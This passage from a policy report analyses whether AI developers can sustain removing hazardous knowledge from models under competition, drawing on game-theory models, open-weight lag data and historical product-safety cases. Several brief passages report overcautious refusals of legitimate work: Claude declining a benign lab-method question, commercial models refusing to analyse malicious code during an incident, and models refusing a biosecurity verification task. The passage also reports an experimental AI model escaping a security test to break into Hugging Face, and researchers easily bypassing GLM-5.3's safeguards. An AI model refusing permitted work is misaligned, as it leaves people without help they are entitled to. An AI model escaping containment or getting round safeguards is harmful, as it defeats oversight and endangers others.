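where $e$ is now the mathematical constant, $k$ is a state's performance after its spending on safety, and $m$ measures how decisive a lead is. With $m=1$, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 per cent chance of winning. With $m=50$, the same lead makes it 99 per cent.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model of two governments competing for one prize, more decisive races were usually more dangerous. Public information about capabilities was safer than private information unless the race was highly decisive, because states that learn they are far apart compete less. The market for assistants is probably not very decisive, since a slightly better product doesn't win over every customer. If $m$ is low for that reason, Armstrong's warning about information may not apply to this market. But companies that sell to millions of customers every month may behave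 quite differently from the governments in the model.

Other work by Trager's group examines what happens when safety becomes easier to achieve. Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version of one of these models, explains that a company can use a safety breakthrough either to sell the same product with less risk or to take on more risk elsewhere and get a better product. Competition pushes companies towards the better product, which can cancel out the whole safety gain. The exception is a company that already pushes performance about as far as it can, since it has little to gain by taking more risk.

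A better filter could have this effect if a company decided that the filter allowed it to publish the weights of a stronger model. Moonshot's last release fits the pattern, because it combined a removal with a large rise in hacking ability, though the company might well have released an equally strong model without removing anything. One objection is that the theory requires a real trade-off between safety and performance. A filter that removed only hazardous virology would barely affect how well a model writes code, so there would be little lost performance to recover.

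*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by Trager's co-authors, models developers that divide their resources between safety and performance, and an outside body that can make computing cheaper for one of them. Under many conditions it is better to subsidise the developer that cares less about safety, because the more careful one won't compromise as much to compete. A government that wanted to fund filtering might likewise get more by paying the company least inclined to do it. This assumes that the government can tell which company that is, and that companies don't make themselves look careless to get the money.

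### How quickly substitutes arrive

In all these models, the outcome depends heavily on how close the competitors are. An open-weight model may be the most important competitor for hosted assistants, because no agreement between the leading companies can take it off the market.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched it on a broad index of ability. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it was 93 days, because no better open model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Earlier leading open models had similar lags, from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025.

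Other general estimates are mostly a little longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private benchmarks may measure the lag more accurately.

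In hacking the lag is somewhat longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute gave models 70 short security tasks and a simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as a closed model released four months earlier, but on the network it only matched one released nearly seven months earlier. A full attempt on the network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with the closed models. In October, Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave that range for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

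A model can be a close substitute in general but a poor one in a particular field. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release by Raschka's measure. But UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of the network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. On ExploitBench, K3 never ran code of its choice, while the strongest models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks. An ordinary customer might have found K3 nearly as good as the leading models, while a skilled attacker would have found it much worse.

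Nobody seems to have measured the lag in biology as carefully. The best evidence is a test by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, described in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In that test, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology and hacking tasks, and it refused none of the dual-use biology or offensive hacking requests.

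A lag of a few months is enough to spoil the cooperative outcome in the two-company game. Suppose both companies remove hazardous virology, and after five months an unrestricted open-weight model appears that suits their dissatisfied customers just as well. For the first five months each company earns at a rate of 10 a year. For the other seven it does as badly as a company that removed the subject alone:

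$$\frac{5}{12}\times 10 + \frac{7}{12}\times(-70) \approx -37$$

The two companies would lose money even if they trusted each other completely. This prediction is too pessimistic for the most demanding customers, because switching would leave them with a model several months out of date in everything else. It is more realistic for a laboratory that needs a competent answer about viruses and doesn't much care which model gives it.

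### What refused users do

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a September blog post by Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, shows how easily such a laboratory can find one. They asked several models to research a method for preparing patient samples. In this method, a soap-like plant compound breaks open the human cells and an enzyme destroys the DNA released, which makes microbial DNA easier to read. Each model could search the web and read papers. Quick, an expert in the technique, graded the reports.

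Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models answered, scoring 60 to 85 per cent depending on the model and its reasoning effort setting. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro shared the top score, and DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. Constantinides and Quick concluded that researchers in fields that Anthropic's classifier treats as risky need a backup model.

This is one question with one grader, and the post doesn't say whether Quick knew which model had written each report. The open models also got their best scores at a higher effort setting than the Claude models used. At the same setting, Anthropic's slightly older Claude Opus 5 scored 75 per cent, level with the best open model. A user who was refused could therefore have switched to another Anthropic model. A knowledge-limited model would probably have tried to answer, and with papers to read it might have done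 reasonably well.

A more urgent case came in the summer of 2026, after an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face first tried to use commercial American models to investigate, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

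In both cases people used another model for the refused task. Neither account mentions anyone cancelling a subscription, and a customer who pays for an assistant that is good at almost everything has little reason to. If most customers keep their subscriptions, a company that removes a narrow subject when its rivals don't might lose far less than $100 million, and the game would look more like the one with loyal customers.

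The wider market gives some support to the opposite view. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, were Chinese and open-weight. OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing a line of code. But open models are much cheaper, and we can't tell from the ranking how many people chose them for price and how many because another model had refused. The ranking also leaves out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

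### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety rules take competitors' conduct into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding which safeguards a dangerous model needs, has done so since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully add to them. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

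That last condition should stop two companies with the same clause from lowering their safeguards in response to each other indefinitely. It offers much less protection when a competitor has almost no safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but if they are right, OpenAI could drop most of its protections against hacking and still have stronger ones than Z.ai.

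Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to have a similar clause, which allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another company passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, on the reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to pause development on its own if its safety measures fell behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. According to *Time*, Anthropic now promises a delay only if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. This closely resembles Armstrong and colleagues' result for public information, in which a team's caution depends on its lead. Moonshot's policy of staying behind the frontier in hacking also depends on its rivals.

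Rules like these can also help safety. In the repeated game, each company keeps removing knowledge because the other threatens to stop if it doesn't. Companies can also make conditional promises that reduce competition. Askell and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2018 commitment to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. But a threat to match a rival works only if carrying it out would hurt the rival. Z.ai gains nothing from OpenAI's classifiers, so the threat of losing them gives it no reason to be careful.

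These clauses cover safeguards in general, and none commits a company to keeping knowledge out of a model. But they make removing knowledge less attractive than using a classifier, which a company can loosen quickly to match its competitors.

### If the knowledge is available anyway

Companies that relax a safeguard because others have done so are relying on the more general argument that restraint achieves nothing once the same help is available elsewhere. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made this argument about restrictions on American developers, telling Hall that they are unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable abilities once capable models are free to download.

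The usual reply is that every company can say this about the others. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models, any one of which would be enough for a person planning an attack, and the expected harm is $1 billion. If only one company removes the knowledge, the attacker uses another company's model and the harm stays the same. Each company can therefore say, correctly, that its own removal would prevent nothing, but if all five removed the knowledge, they would prevent the whole $1 billion. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed cases with this structure in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself.

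This reply is a good argument for an agreement but a weak one for acting alone, because a company that removes the knowledge while the other four do nothing will have prevented no harm. An agreement also wouldn't help against a model that people have already downloaded, because its maker can't withdraw it.

Stoica's argument is weaker where the substitute is worse or comes later. An attacker who had to use Kimi K3 in July instead of the best closed model would have failed at many tasks that the closed model could do. A delay can also be valuable. Anthropic first released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who according to Fasano and colleagues found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities, arrived about five months after Mythos Preview. Anthropic gained that time by restricting access, and removing the knowledge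 from the model would have kept it from the defenders as well. A delay of a few months would probably achieve less in biology, because developing a vaccine and vaccinating a population takes much longer than fixing software.

The argument is therefore strongest for a company whose model is no better than what anyone can download, and weakest for the company in the lead. Some developers also train their models on answers from a competitor's more advanced model. To the extent that they do, knowledge that the leader leaves out of its model is harder for them to copy.

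Even where the argument is correct, it covers only the benefit to the public and not the company's own costs. If an attacker uses someone else's model, the company that removed the knowledge still avoids the $50 million bill. A company that fears lawsuits may therefore have a financial reason to remove knowledge that is freely available elsewhere, even though removing it does almost nothing for safety.

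## Which safety restrictions on other products gave way to competition?

Developers have been removing knowledge from AI models for only about four years, which is too short to show whether the practice can survive competition. Sceptics can point to older products whose safety measures did not last. Competition clearly weakened those measures in the first of the four cases below. Its role in the other three is harder to establish, and it may have played no role in the case of drones.

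### Smith & Wesson's agreement with the government

In early 2000 Smith & Wesson, then the largest gun maker in the United States, faced more than 30 lawsuits. Cities had filed many of them to make the industry pay for the costs of shootings, copying the states' suits against tobacco companies. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) was also threatening to sue on behalf of public housing authorities. According to Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, which relies heavily on the memoir of Andrew Cuomo, then the housing secretary, Cuomo's staff approached five gun makers, and at first none replied. In January Smith & Wesson's chief executive, Ed Shultz, agreed to talk. Glock joined the talks in February and left in early March.

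The two sides announced an agreement on 17 March. Smith & Wesson promised internal locks on all its guns within 24 months and handguns that a child under six could not readily fire, according to the summary in HUD's *Agreement Between Smith & Wesson and the Departments of the Treasury*. It would also spend 2 per cent of its firearms revenue on "smart guns", which fire only for an authorised user. To sell its guns, shops had to agree to sell only to people who had passed a safety course and to make anyone buying several handguns wait 14 days for all but the first. In return, the cities, states and federal departments that signed would drop their lawsuits or refrain from suing.

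Two clauses in Smith & Wesson's agreement protected the company from taking the most expensive steps alone. It would put smart-gun technology in its new models within three years, but in every new gun only if the eight largest manufacturers agreed. It would match any stricter agreement that other makers signed, once the signatories together accounted for half of American handgun sales. The rules for shops had no such condition.

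The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun owners' lobby, called the deal a sellout and started a boycott. It argued that the new rules would cover every make of gun in a shop, which gave dealers a reason to drop the brand. The dealers had not been at the negotiations. Sipos (2002) observes in *The Disappearing Settlement*, a law review article about the agreement, that people who regulate by private contract bargain for their own advantage and tend to think little about the burden on everyone else.

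Smith & Wesson's net sales fell 37 per cent, from $112.0 million in the year to April 2000 to $70.7 million the following year, according to accounts filed by Saf-T-Hammer (2001). Saf-T-Hammer, a small maker of gun locks, bought the company in May 2001 for $15 million and guaranteed a $30 million debt. The previous owner, the British conglomerate Tomkins, had paid more than $100 million in 1987. *Smith & Wesson bites the bullet* (Associated Press, 2001) reported that by the summer of 2000 a rival, Sturm, Ruger, had overtaken Smith & Wesson in the number of handguns sold.

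A national slump in handgun sales contributed to the loss along with the boycott. ABC News' *Falling Sales Concern Gun Industry* described the slump and quoted the owner of a large Georgia gun shop whose sales had dropped about 20 per cent in a year. Smith & Wesson's accounts help to separate the two causes because they list foreign sales, which fell by only 8 per cent. Subtracting these from total sales shows that American sales fell by 42 per cent, from $95.5 million in the first year to $55.6 million in the second. If the whole American market had shrunk as much as the Georgia shop's sales, that would explain about half of the domestic loss. The boycott is the obvious explanation for most of the rest.

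The agreement hardly changed Smith & Wesson's guns. The Violence Policy Center's *Smith & Wesson "Clarification" of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker*, a gun-control group's attack on the deal, pointed out that the company already supplied trigger locks with every handgun and was working on smart guns. Customers punished the company for making a deal with the government, though few of them could have noticed any difference in the product. An AI developer could likewise lose sales by announcing that it had removed knowledge from a model, even if hardly any user would run into the gap. But no group of AI customers is as well organised as the NRA, and the people who complained about Stable Diffusion 2.0 had received a worse product.

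Other gun makers refused to sign the agreement, though Glock considered it for a few days, partly because it feared losing police contracts. By Cuomo's account, the rest decided to wait for the presidential election in November, because George W. Bush's home state of Texas had already barred cities from suing gun makers. In terms of the break-even rule, they expected the internalised share of harm to fall. It did fall, as the Bush administration backed away from the agreement in 2001 and Congress gave the industry broad protection from lawsuits in 2005.

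Smith & Wesson got very little for its concessions. Nine of the eleven cities and counties that signed the agreement had suits pending against the company, which told investors in its *Form 10-KSB* (2002) that none of the nine had dismissed its case on the promised terms. The company also argued that the agreement was not legally binding, and said it had informal confirmation that HUD would not enforce it. It warned that compliance could hurt sales, particularly because "none of our competitors are bound by similar agreements". Sales were already recovering, with the company reporting $69.0 million for the nine months to January 2003, up from $52.8 million a year earlier.

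### DJI's no-fly zones

DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the world market for small drones, introduced geofencing in 2013, although no American law required it. The drone compares its satellite position with a stored map and will not fly into certain areas, such as the airspace around airports and prisons. In 2015, after several near misses at John F. Kennedy Airport in New York, Senator Chuck Schumer proposed making geofencing compulsory on every drone sold in the country. The bill stalled, which left DJI free to remove the restriction. Leswing (2015) commented in *Fortune* that the stalled bill might not matter, since the industry seemed ready to deal with the problem itself.

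On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced its own map of the United States with official data from the Federal Aviation Administration and turned its no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones" (DJI, 2025). Pilots who approach one now see a warning, which they can dismiss and fly on. DJI believes responsibility should rest with the pilot, and it gave two main reasons for the change. Aviation authorities had published few rules for drones in 2013 but now had detailed maps and enforced them. Many drones also now broadcast their identity and position through a system called Remote ID, which makes offenders easier to catch.

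Critics doubted that pilots could be trusted to avoid restricted airspace without geofencing. Days before DJI removed it, a DJI drone had hit an aircraft fighting wildfires in Los Angeles. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) suggested that the collision cast doubt on whether some pilots would follow the rules. The EurAsian Times' *Beijing Removes "Geo-Fencing" From DJI Drones In The U.S* noted that investigators had not yet found the drone's operator, which complicates DJI's argument about enforcement. However, geofencing was still in force at the time and had failed to prevent the collision.

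DJI's own explanation for the change fits the timeline better than the threat of a US ban does, because DJI had begun making the same change in Britain and several European Union countries a year earlier. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* called the timing interesting because the United States was considering a ban on DJI's products. A company that expects to lose a market has less reason to protect its reputation there.

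There is no sign that competition forced DJI's decision. DJI kept the restriction for more than eleven years while it led the market, and it did not mention losing customers to drones without geofencing. It may still have had commercial motives. A pilot with permission to fly near an airport gains nothing from a drone that won't fly there, and maintaining a private map of the world's restricted airspace costs money.

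Geofencing is also much more like a model refusing a request than a model lacking knowledge. The drones were always physically capable of flying over airports, and DJI removed the restriction from drones it had already sold by updating an app.

### Weakened encryption for foreign customers

American software companies spent much of the 1990s selling a deliberately weakened product abroad. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and the strength of a well-designed system depends largely on the length of the key in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys in the United States, but the usual version for export used 40-bit keys. The ratio between the numbers of possible keys is

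$$\frac{2^{128}}{2^{40}} = 2^{88} \approx 3 \times 10^{26}$$

In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message encrypted with the export version in eight days, using about 120 computers.

The American government required companies to weaken the encryption they sold abroad. It said it needed the controls for national security, foreign policy and law enforcement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. In practice, it wanted to keep reading foreign communications. The rules applied to all American companies, so only foreign companies could win customers abroad by offering stronger encryption.

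Walker (1993), the president of a computer security company, told Congress that the export controls penalised American business without keeping good encryption from foreigners. By the end of the decade, more than 900 software makers in nearly 70 countries were selling strong encryption, according to FEE, a free-market group that reported the industry's case. Some foreign companies sold add-ons that strengthened the weak encryption in American exports. Like fine-tuning a filtered open-weight model, these add-ons let customers keep the product without accepting its main defect.

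How much the controls cost American companies is uncertain. In the mid-1990s the Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of computer company chief executives, warned that they could lose up to $60 billion in sales by 2000. But licensing records show that in the 1999 fiscal year the government approved encryption exports worth about $3.7 billion and refused only $13 million. Those refusals understate the problem, since they leave out customers who bought elsewhere and products that companies never tried to export. Still, the industry's figure looks high beside the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls*, which put the recent cost to the economy of controls on all kinds of product at between $500 million and $14 billion. The gap is partly because the industry counted lost sales, while the report estimated the cost to the economy. A lost sale usually costs the country only a fraction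 of its value, because the people and equipment involved can produce something else, although this doesn't help the company that lost it.

Foreign competition was the industry's best political argument. At a 1999 U.S. Senate hearing, supporters of a bill called the PROTECT Act proposed allowing exports of strong encryption whenever foreign products of the same strength were generally available. This would have made a legal test out of the argument that restraint is pointless when others sell the same thing. Researchers at George Washington University surveyed foreign products that year and presented their findings to Congress. In its own description of the work, *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*, the university says that the survey arguably led to changes in the rules.

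In January 2000 the Clinton administration let companies export encryption of almost any strength to most foreign customers after a one-time review. Besides competitive pressure, the administration faced opposition from privacy groups, which had campaigned against the export controls for years. In 1999 a federal appeals court had also ruled that the controls violated a mathematician's freedom of speech, though it later withdrew the decision to rehear the case.

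This is the best of the four cases for judging what would happen if only one country made its AI companies remove knowledge. The restriction stayed in force after foreign substitutes appeared. It lasted at least six years after Walker's complaint, and American companies still led the world software market when it ended. A binding rule can evidently last for years after critics call it useless, especially when customers have many other reasons to buy the product.

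The comparison is less exact on safety, because weak encryption exposed honest customers to thieves and spies, whereas a biologist whose assistant lacks some knowledge of virology is only inconvenienced. The harm also continued after the rule ended. In 2015 security researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them. Foreign companies could also match American encryption at once, because the methods were public. Open-weight AI models generally trail the best closed ones by months, so a rule that bound only the leading country's developers would at least delay access to the most capable systems.

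### Ford's 1956 safety campaign

The saying that safety doesn't sell comes from Ford's experience with its 1956 models, which introduced a set of safety features called Lifeguard Design. Every car came with stronger door latches, a steering wheel that gave way in a crash and a safer mirror. Seat belts and padding for the dashboard and sun visors were optional, and cost $25 together or $16 for the padding alone. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30 per cent, to $21.8 million, and set aside a third of it to promote safety. Chevrolet, part of General Motors, advertised speed and style and outsold Ford. By March Ford had new advertisements without the safety theme. *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, a note by The Henry Ford museum on one of the original advertisements, records that many people in the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell.

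Ronan's *Seat Belts* (1979), a study for the US Department of Transportation, tested that conclusion against sales figures and found little support for it. Ford's share of new car registrations rose from 27.6 per cent in 1955 to 28.4 per cent in 1956, although industry sales fell. GM's share stayed at 50.8 per cent. Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* also finds little evidence that Ford lost ground to Chevrolet. If safety advertising put some buyers off, it must have attracted about as many others, or something else made up for the loss. Styling should have worked against Ford, because Chevrolet had substantially restyled its cars and Ford had barely changed its own.

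The options also sold better than the legend suggests. Ford reported that 45 per cent of buyers ordered the padding and one in seven ordered seat belts, though Ronan also gives a figure of 11.2 per cent for belts. By comparison, only 4 per cent had ordered power steering in its first year. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, told Congress that demand for belts far exceeded expectations. Suppliers used to making about 50 buckles a month had to produce 1,000 a day.

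Ronan's study sympathises with the safety campaigners and takes much of its evidence from Ford's own publicity and from Ralph Nader, the industry's best-known critic. At least six in seven buyers declined the belts despite one of the industry's largest advertising campaigns. Another carmaker, Nash, put belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that owners had used only 1,000 of them. A fair reading is that safety sold moderately well in 1956 and did Ford no visible harm.

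It is less clear why Ford stopped. The company's executives blamed falling sales, and they did order the change shortly after GM pulled ahead in late December. Nader's account, which Ronan repeats, is instead that GM executives telephoned Ford to complain that talk of crashes would frighten people away from cars altogether, and also appealed to former colleagues who now held senior posts there. If so, GM was trying to stop a rival from raising an uncomfortable subject, which is unlike the defection in the two-company game. Competition had even helped for a few months, since GM had not planned to offer seat belts but made them an option too after Ford's launch.

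The University of Illinois Archives' *The Greatest Show of Love* (2022) states that Ford scrapped the Lifeguard package the following year, for reasons that historians still debate. According to Ronan, Ford kept the package and dropped only the advertising. The difference matters for AI because a developer can remove knowledge from a model without making the removal a selling point.

Seat belts are a poor analogy for missing knowledge in other respects, because they add something to the product and protect the person who pays for them. Ford's door latches are a closer match, since they were standard on every car. Buyers accepted them with no visible effect on Ford's market share, and a developer who removes a very narrow subject from a general assistant might hope for the same result.

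### What the four cases can show

In all four cases the people in charge could easily reverse the decision. DJI updated an app, Ford changed its advertisements, the American government rewrote a regulation, and Smith & Wesson's new owners treated the agreement as void. AI companies can also reverse filtering, though it looks more permanent, because they train new models often. A company that regrets a filter can leave it out of the next model without telling anybody.

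Beliefs about lost sales also mattered at least as much as measured losses. Only Smith & Wesson's accounts show that sales fell sharply after the safety measure, by more than a general slump can explain. Ford's managers acted on an impression that the market figures don't support, and the software industry cited forecasts when it lobbied. An AI company could likewise give up filtering because of a few angry customers or one bad quarter.

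The cases differ most in what kept the restrictions in place. Smith & Wesson acted under threat of lawsuits, and its rivals held out because they expected the threat to disappear. The encryption rules were legally binding and survived years of complaints from the companies they covered. At DJI and Ford, the restrictions rested only on the company's own judgment and its managers' support. As a product, weakened encryption most resembles a knowledge-limited model, because the exported software lacked the ability that foreign buyers wanted.

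This report includes these four cases because the restriction or the campaign ended, so they don't show how often such measures fail. Restrictions that lasted need separate study, and they are harder to find because people seldom write about a safety feature that nobody fought over. According to Ronan, Ford kept fitting its stronger door latches after 1956, yet the industry remembered the whole episode as a failure.

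## Which safety restrictions on other products lasted, and what held them up?

Ford's stronger door latches survived partly because they cost little and nobody objected to them. Three other safety measures reduced somebody's sales or convenience, but all three have lasted at least 16 years. Many DNA manufacturers check orders for dangerous sequences, OxyContin comes only in a tablet that is hard to crush, and American pharmacies keep an effective decongestant behind the counter.

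### Manufacturers that check DNA orders

A laboratory can order DNA online by sending a manufacturer the sequence, and the molecule arrives by post. Nearly all orders are harmless, but a skilled person could assemble the right pieces into a dangerous virus. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat. The episode drew considerable attention to the screening of DNA orders, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a paper from EBRC, an engineering biology research group.

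In November 2009, five manufacturers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains that members compare every order with databases of dangerous organisms, and a human expert reviews possible matches. Members also check customers, keep records, and refuse and report suspicious orders. By 2022 the consortium had 23 members. EBRC notes that a company has to demonstrate its screening to join but never has to repeat the test.

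Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium are the closest parallel to an AI developer that removes knowledge while its rivals don't, because they bear screening costs that other manufacturers avoid. How much of the market they cover is uncertain. In the consortium's founding announcement, *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the five companies claimed about 80 per cent of world capacity. People still quote that figure, but RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) describes it as unverified. RAND cites a newer estimate that five large member companies earn 45 to 50 per cent of the world's gene synthesis revenue. It also cites a directory of 1,000 manufacturers that lists 69 as screening and 16 as not screening. The practices of the other 915 are largely unknown.

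Screening is cheap for most orders. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites average costs of £0.10 for checking the sequence and £0.95 for checking the customer, or about $1.40 together. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Screening therefore adds 0.7 to 2 per cent to the cost of an order. But when a sequence raises an alarm, checking the customer costs about £73, which can be more than the DNA itself.

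Acelas and colleagues found that AI assistance cut the cost of investigating a customer from $14.04 to $1.18, with similar accuracy. They had to exclude several OpenAI and Anthropic models because these frequently refused the task on biosecurity grounds.

Delay may matter more to customers than the price. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* warns that companies that screen orders risk losing customers who want faster service and fewer questions. Most of the manufacturers RAND interviewed wanted a law requiring everyone to screen, saying they could not compete with companies that didn't. Others said screening had not hurt their business.

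### Why the companies kept screening

Screening by DNA manufacturers has lasted for 17 years, even though they have little reason to do it in narrow financial terms. Nobody is known to have built a weapon from synthetic DNA, and IFP points out that investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA to its maker, so the share of any harm that a manufacturer would pay for must be very low. Screening has probably lasted because several modest incentives outweigh a modest cost.

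One reason screening has lasted is the structure of the market. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) reports that about four companies control much of the bulk trade and that their advantage comes from manufacturing on a large scale. A small rival that skips a $1.40 check saves far too little to overcome that advantage. Industry representatives also fear that even a near miss could damage the reputation of all the companies, so each has a reason to want the others to screen, as in the repeated game with a shared reputation. Hovde and colleagues work for or alongside groups that want a mandate, and they drew partly on interviews with companies that already supported one.

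Screening can also help DNA companies win sales. In 2024 the American government told researchers with federal grants to buy DNA only from companies that screen. German law didn't require screening, but IFP describes a German manufacturer that began using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

The White House issued a stricter version on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, researchers with federal life-science funding will have to use certified suppliers, which must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. Violators can lose eligibility for federal money for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover private buyers, so a manufacturer that sells only to them still has little reason to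 pay for screening. Two bills before Congress would close that gap.

The consortium has lasted without a rule that binds every seller. Britain has only voluntary guidance on screening. The European Commission has proposed compulsory screening, with fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide revenue, but Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, don't expect the proposal to be adopted until 2027.

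It is unclear whether screening DNA orders has prevented much misuse. Berman (2026) reports in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology obtained fragments of the 1918 influenza virus in 2024 to expose gaps in screening. IFP's writers had a short piece of the Ebola genome sent to their shared office without being asked any questions. An attacker can also split an order between suppliers or make the DNA with a benchtop machine. Any harm displaced by screening would take these routes, but there is none to count because nobody has documented an attack.

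A simple calculation shows why the unscreened part of the market matters so much. Suppose an attacker can't tell which manufacturers screen and picks one at random. Let $c$ be the share that screen, and assume that screening always catches the order. After a refusal, the attempt ends with probability $r$, because the police intervene or the attacker gives up. Otherwise the attacker picks again. The probability $P$ of eventually getting the DNA is

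$$P = (1-c) + c(1-r)P, \quad \text{so} \quad P = \frac{1-c}{1-c(1-r)}$$

If half of all refusals end the attempt, the attacker succeeds 89 per cent of the time when 20 per cent of manufacturers screen, 67 per cent when half do, and 33 per cent when 80 per cent do. The more detailed model in IFP's guide also shows little benefit until coverage passes 50 or 60 per cent. RAND likewise estimates that Europe would gain a net €193 million a year from voluntary screening and €4.6 billion from a mandate. RAND's estimates depend on guesses about very rare disasters. Sentinel Bio, whose staff wrote IFP's guide, helped fund RAND's study.

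If $r$ is zero, the attacker always succeeds eventually unless every manufacturer screens. AI developers are close to this position. A manufacturer that refuses an order can report the person who placed it, but a knowledge-limited model's poor answer alerts nobody by itself, and the user can ask another model a minute later. Filtering by only some developers would therefore do little to stop a persistent attacker, although a company that hosts its model could raise $r$ by also monitoring requests.

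### OxyContin's tamper-resistant tablet

Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid painkiller oxycodone, in 1996. Each tablet held 12 hours' worth of the drug, and people who crushed it could snort or inject the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue stopped shipping the original and replaced it with a tablet that resists crushing and turns into a thick gel in water.

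The switch also protected Purdue's business. Its main patents on the original expired on 16 April 2013, when other companies could have begun selling cheap copies. That same day, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ruled that the original had left the market for safety reasons and said it would not approve any copies. Purdue held newer patents on the replacement, though courts later struck down several of them.

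Patrick Radden Keefe reports in *Empire of Pain* (2021) that sales of Purdue's 80-milligram OxyContin tablets fell by about a quarter after the safety change. But Purdue could have lost more to generic copies, which commonly take 80 per cent of a popular drug's sales when it loses its patents. At that rate, Purdue would have kept $20 of every $100 in sales, compared with $75 if it gave up a quarter of its sales to keep the copies out.

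Endo also replaced its opioid Opana ER with a crush-resistant version, in 2012, and asked the FDA to block copies of the old one. The FDA refused in May 2013 because it doubted that the new tablets deterred abuse, and generic manufacturers kept selling the old version. Canada's government allowed generic copies of Purdue's original OxyContin in late 2012. Purdue's patents gave it a reason to restrict its own product, but only a regulator could stop other companies from selling the unrestricted version.

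Some users found the old tablets in Canada, where Purdue was still selling them in early 2011. Tara Gomes and colleagues found that by that February, pharmacies near the tunnel from Detroit to Windsor, Ontario, were dispensing about four times as many tablets as they had when the American version changed.

Many more people turned to heroin. American heroin deaths rose from about 3,000 in 2010 to about 13,000 in 2015. To find out how much of this was due to the reformulation, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states according to how common OxyContin misuse had been beforehand. Heroin death rates rose fastest where misuse had been most common, a pattern that heroin becoming cheaper across the country would not explain by itself. They attributed up to 80 per cent of the increase in heroin deaths since 2010 to the reformulation,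 and found much less evidence that it had reduced opioid deaths overall.

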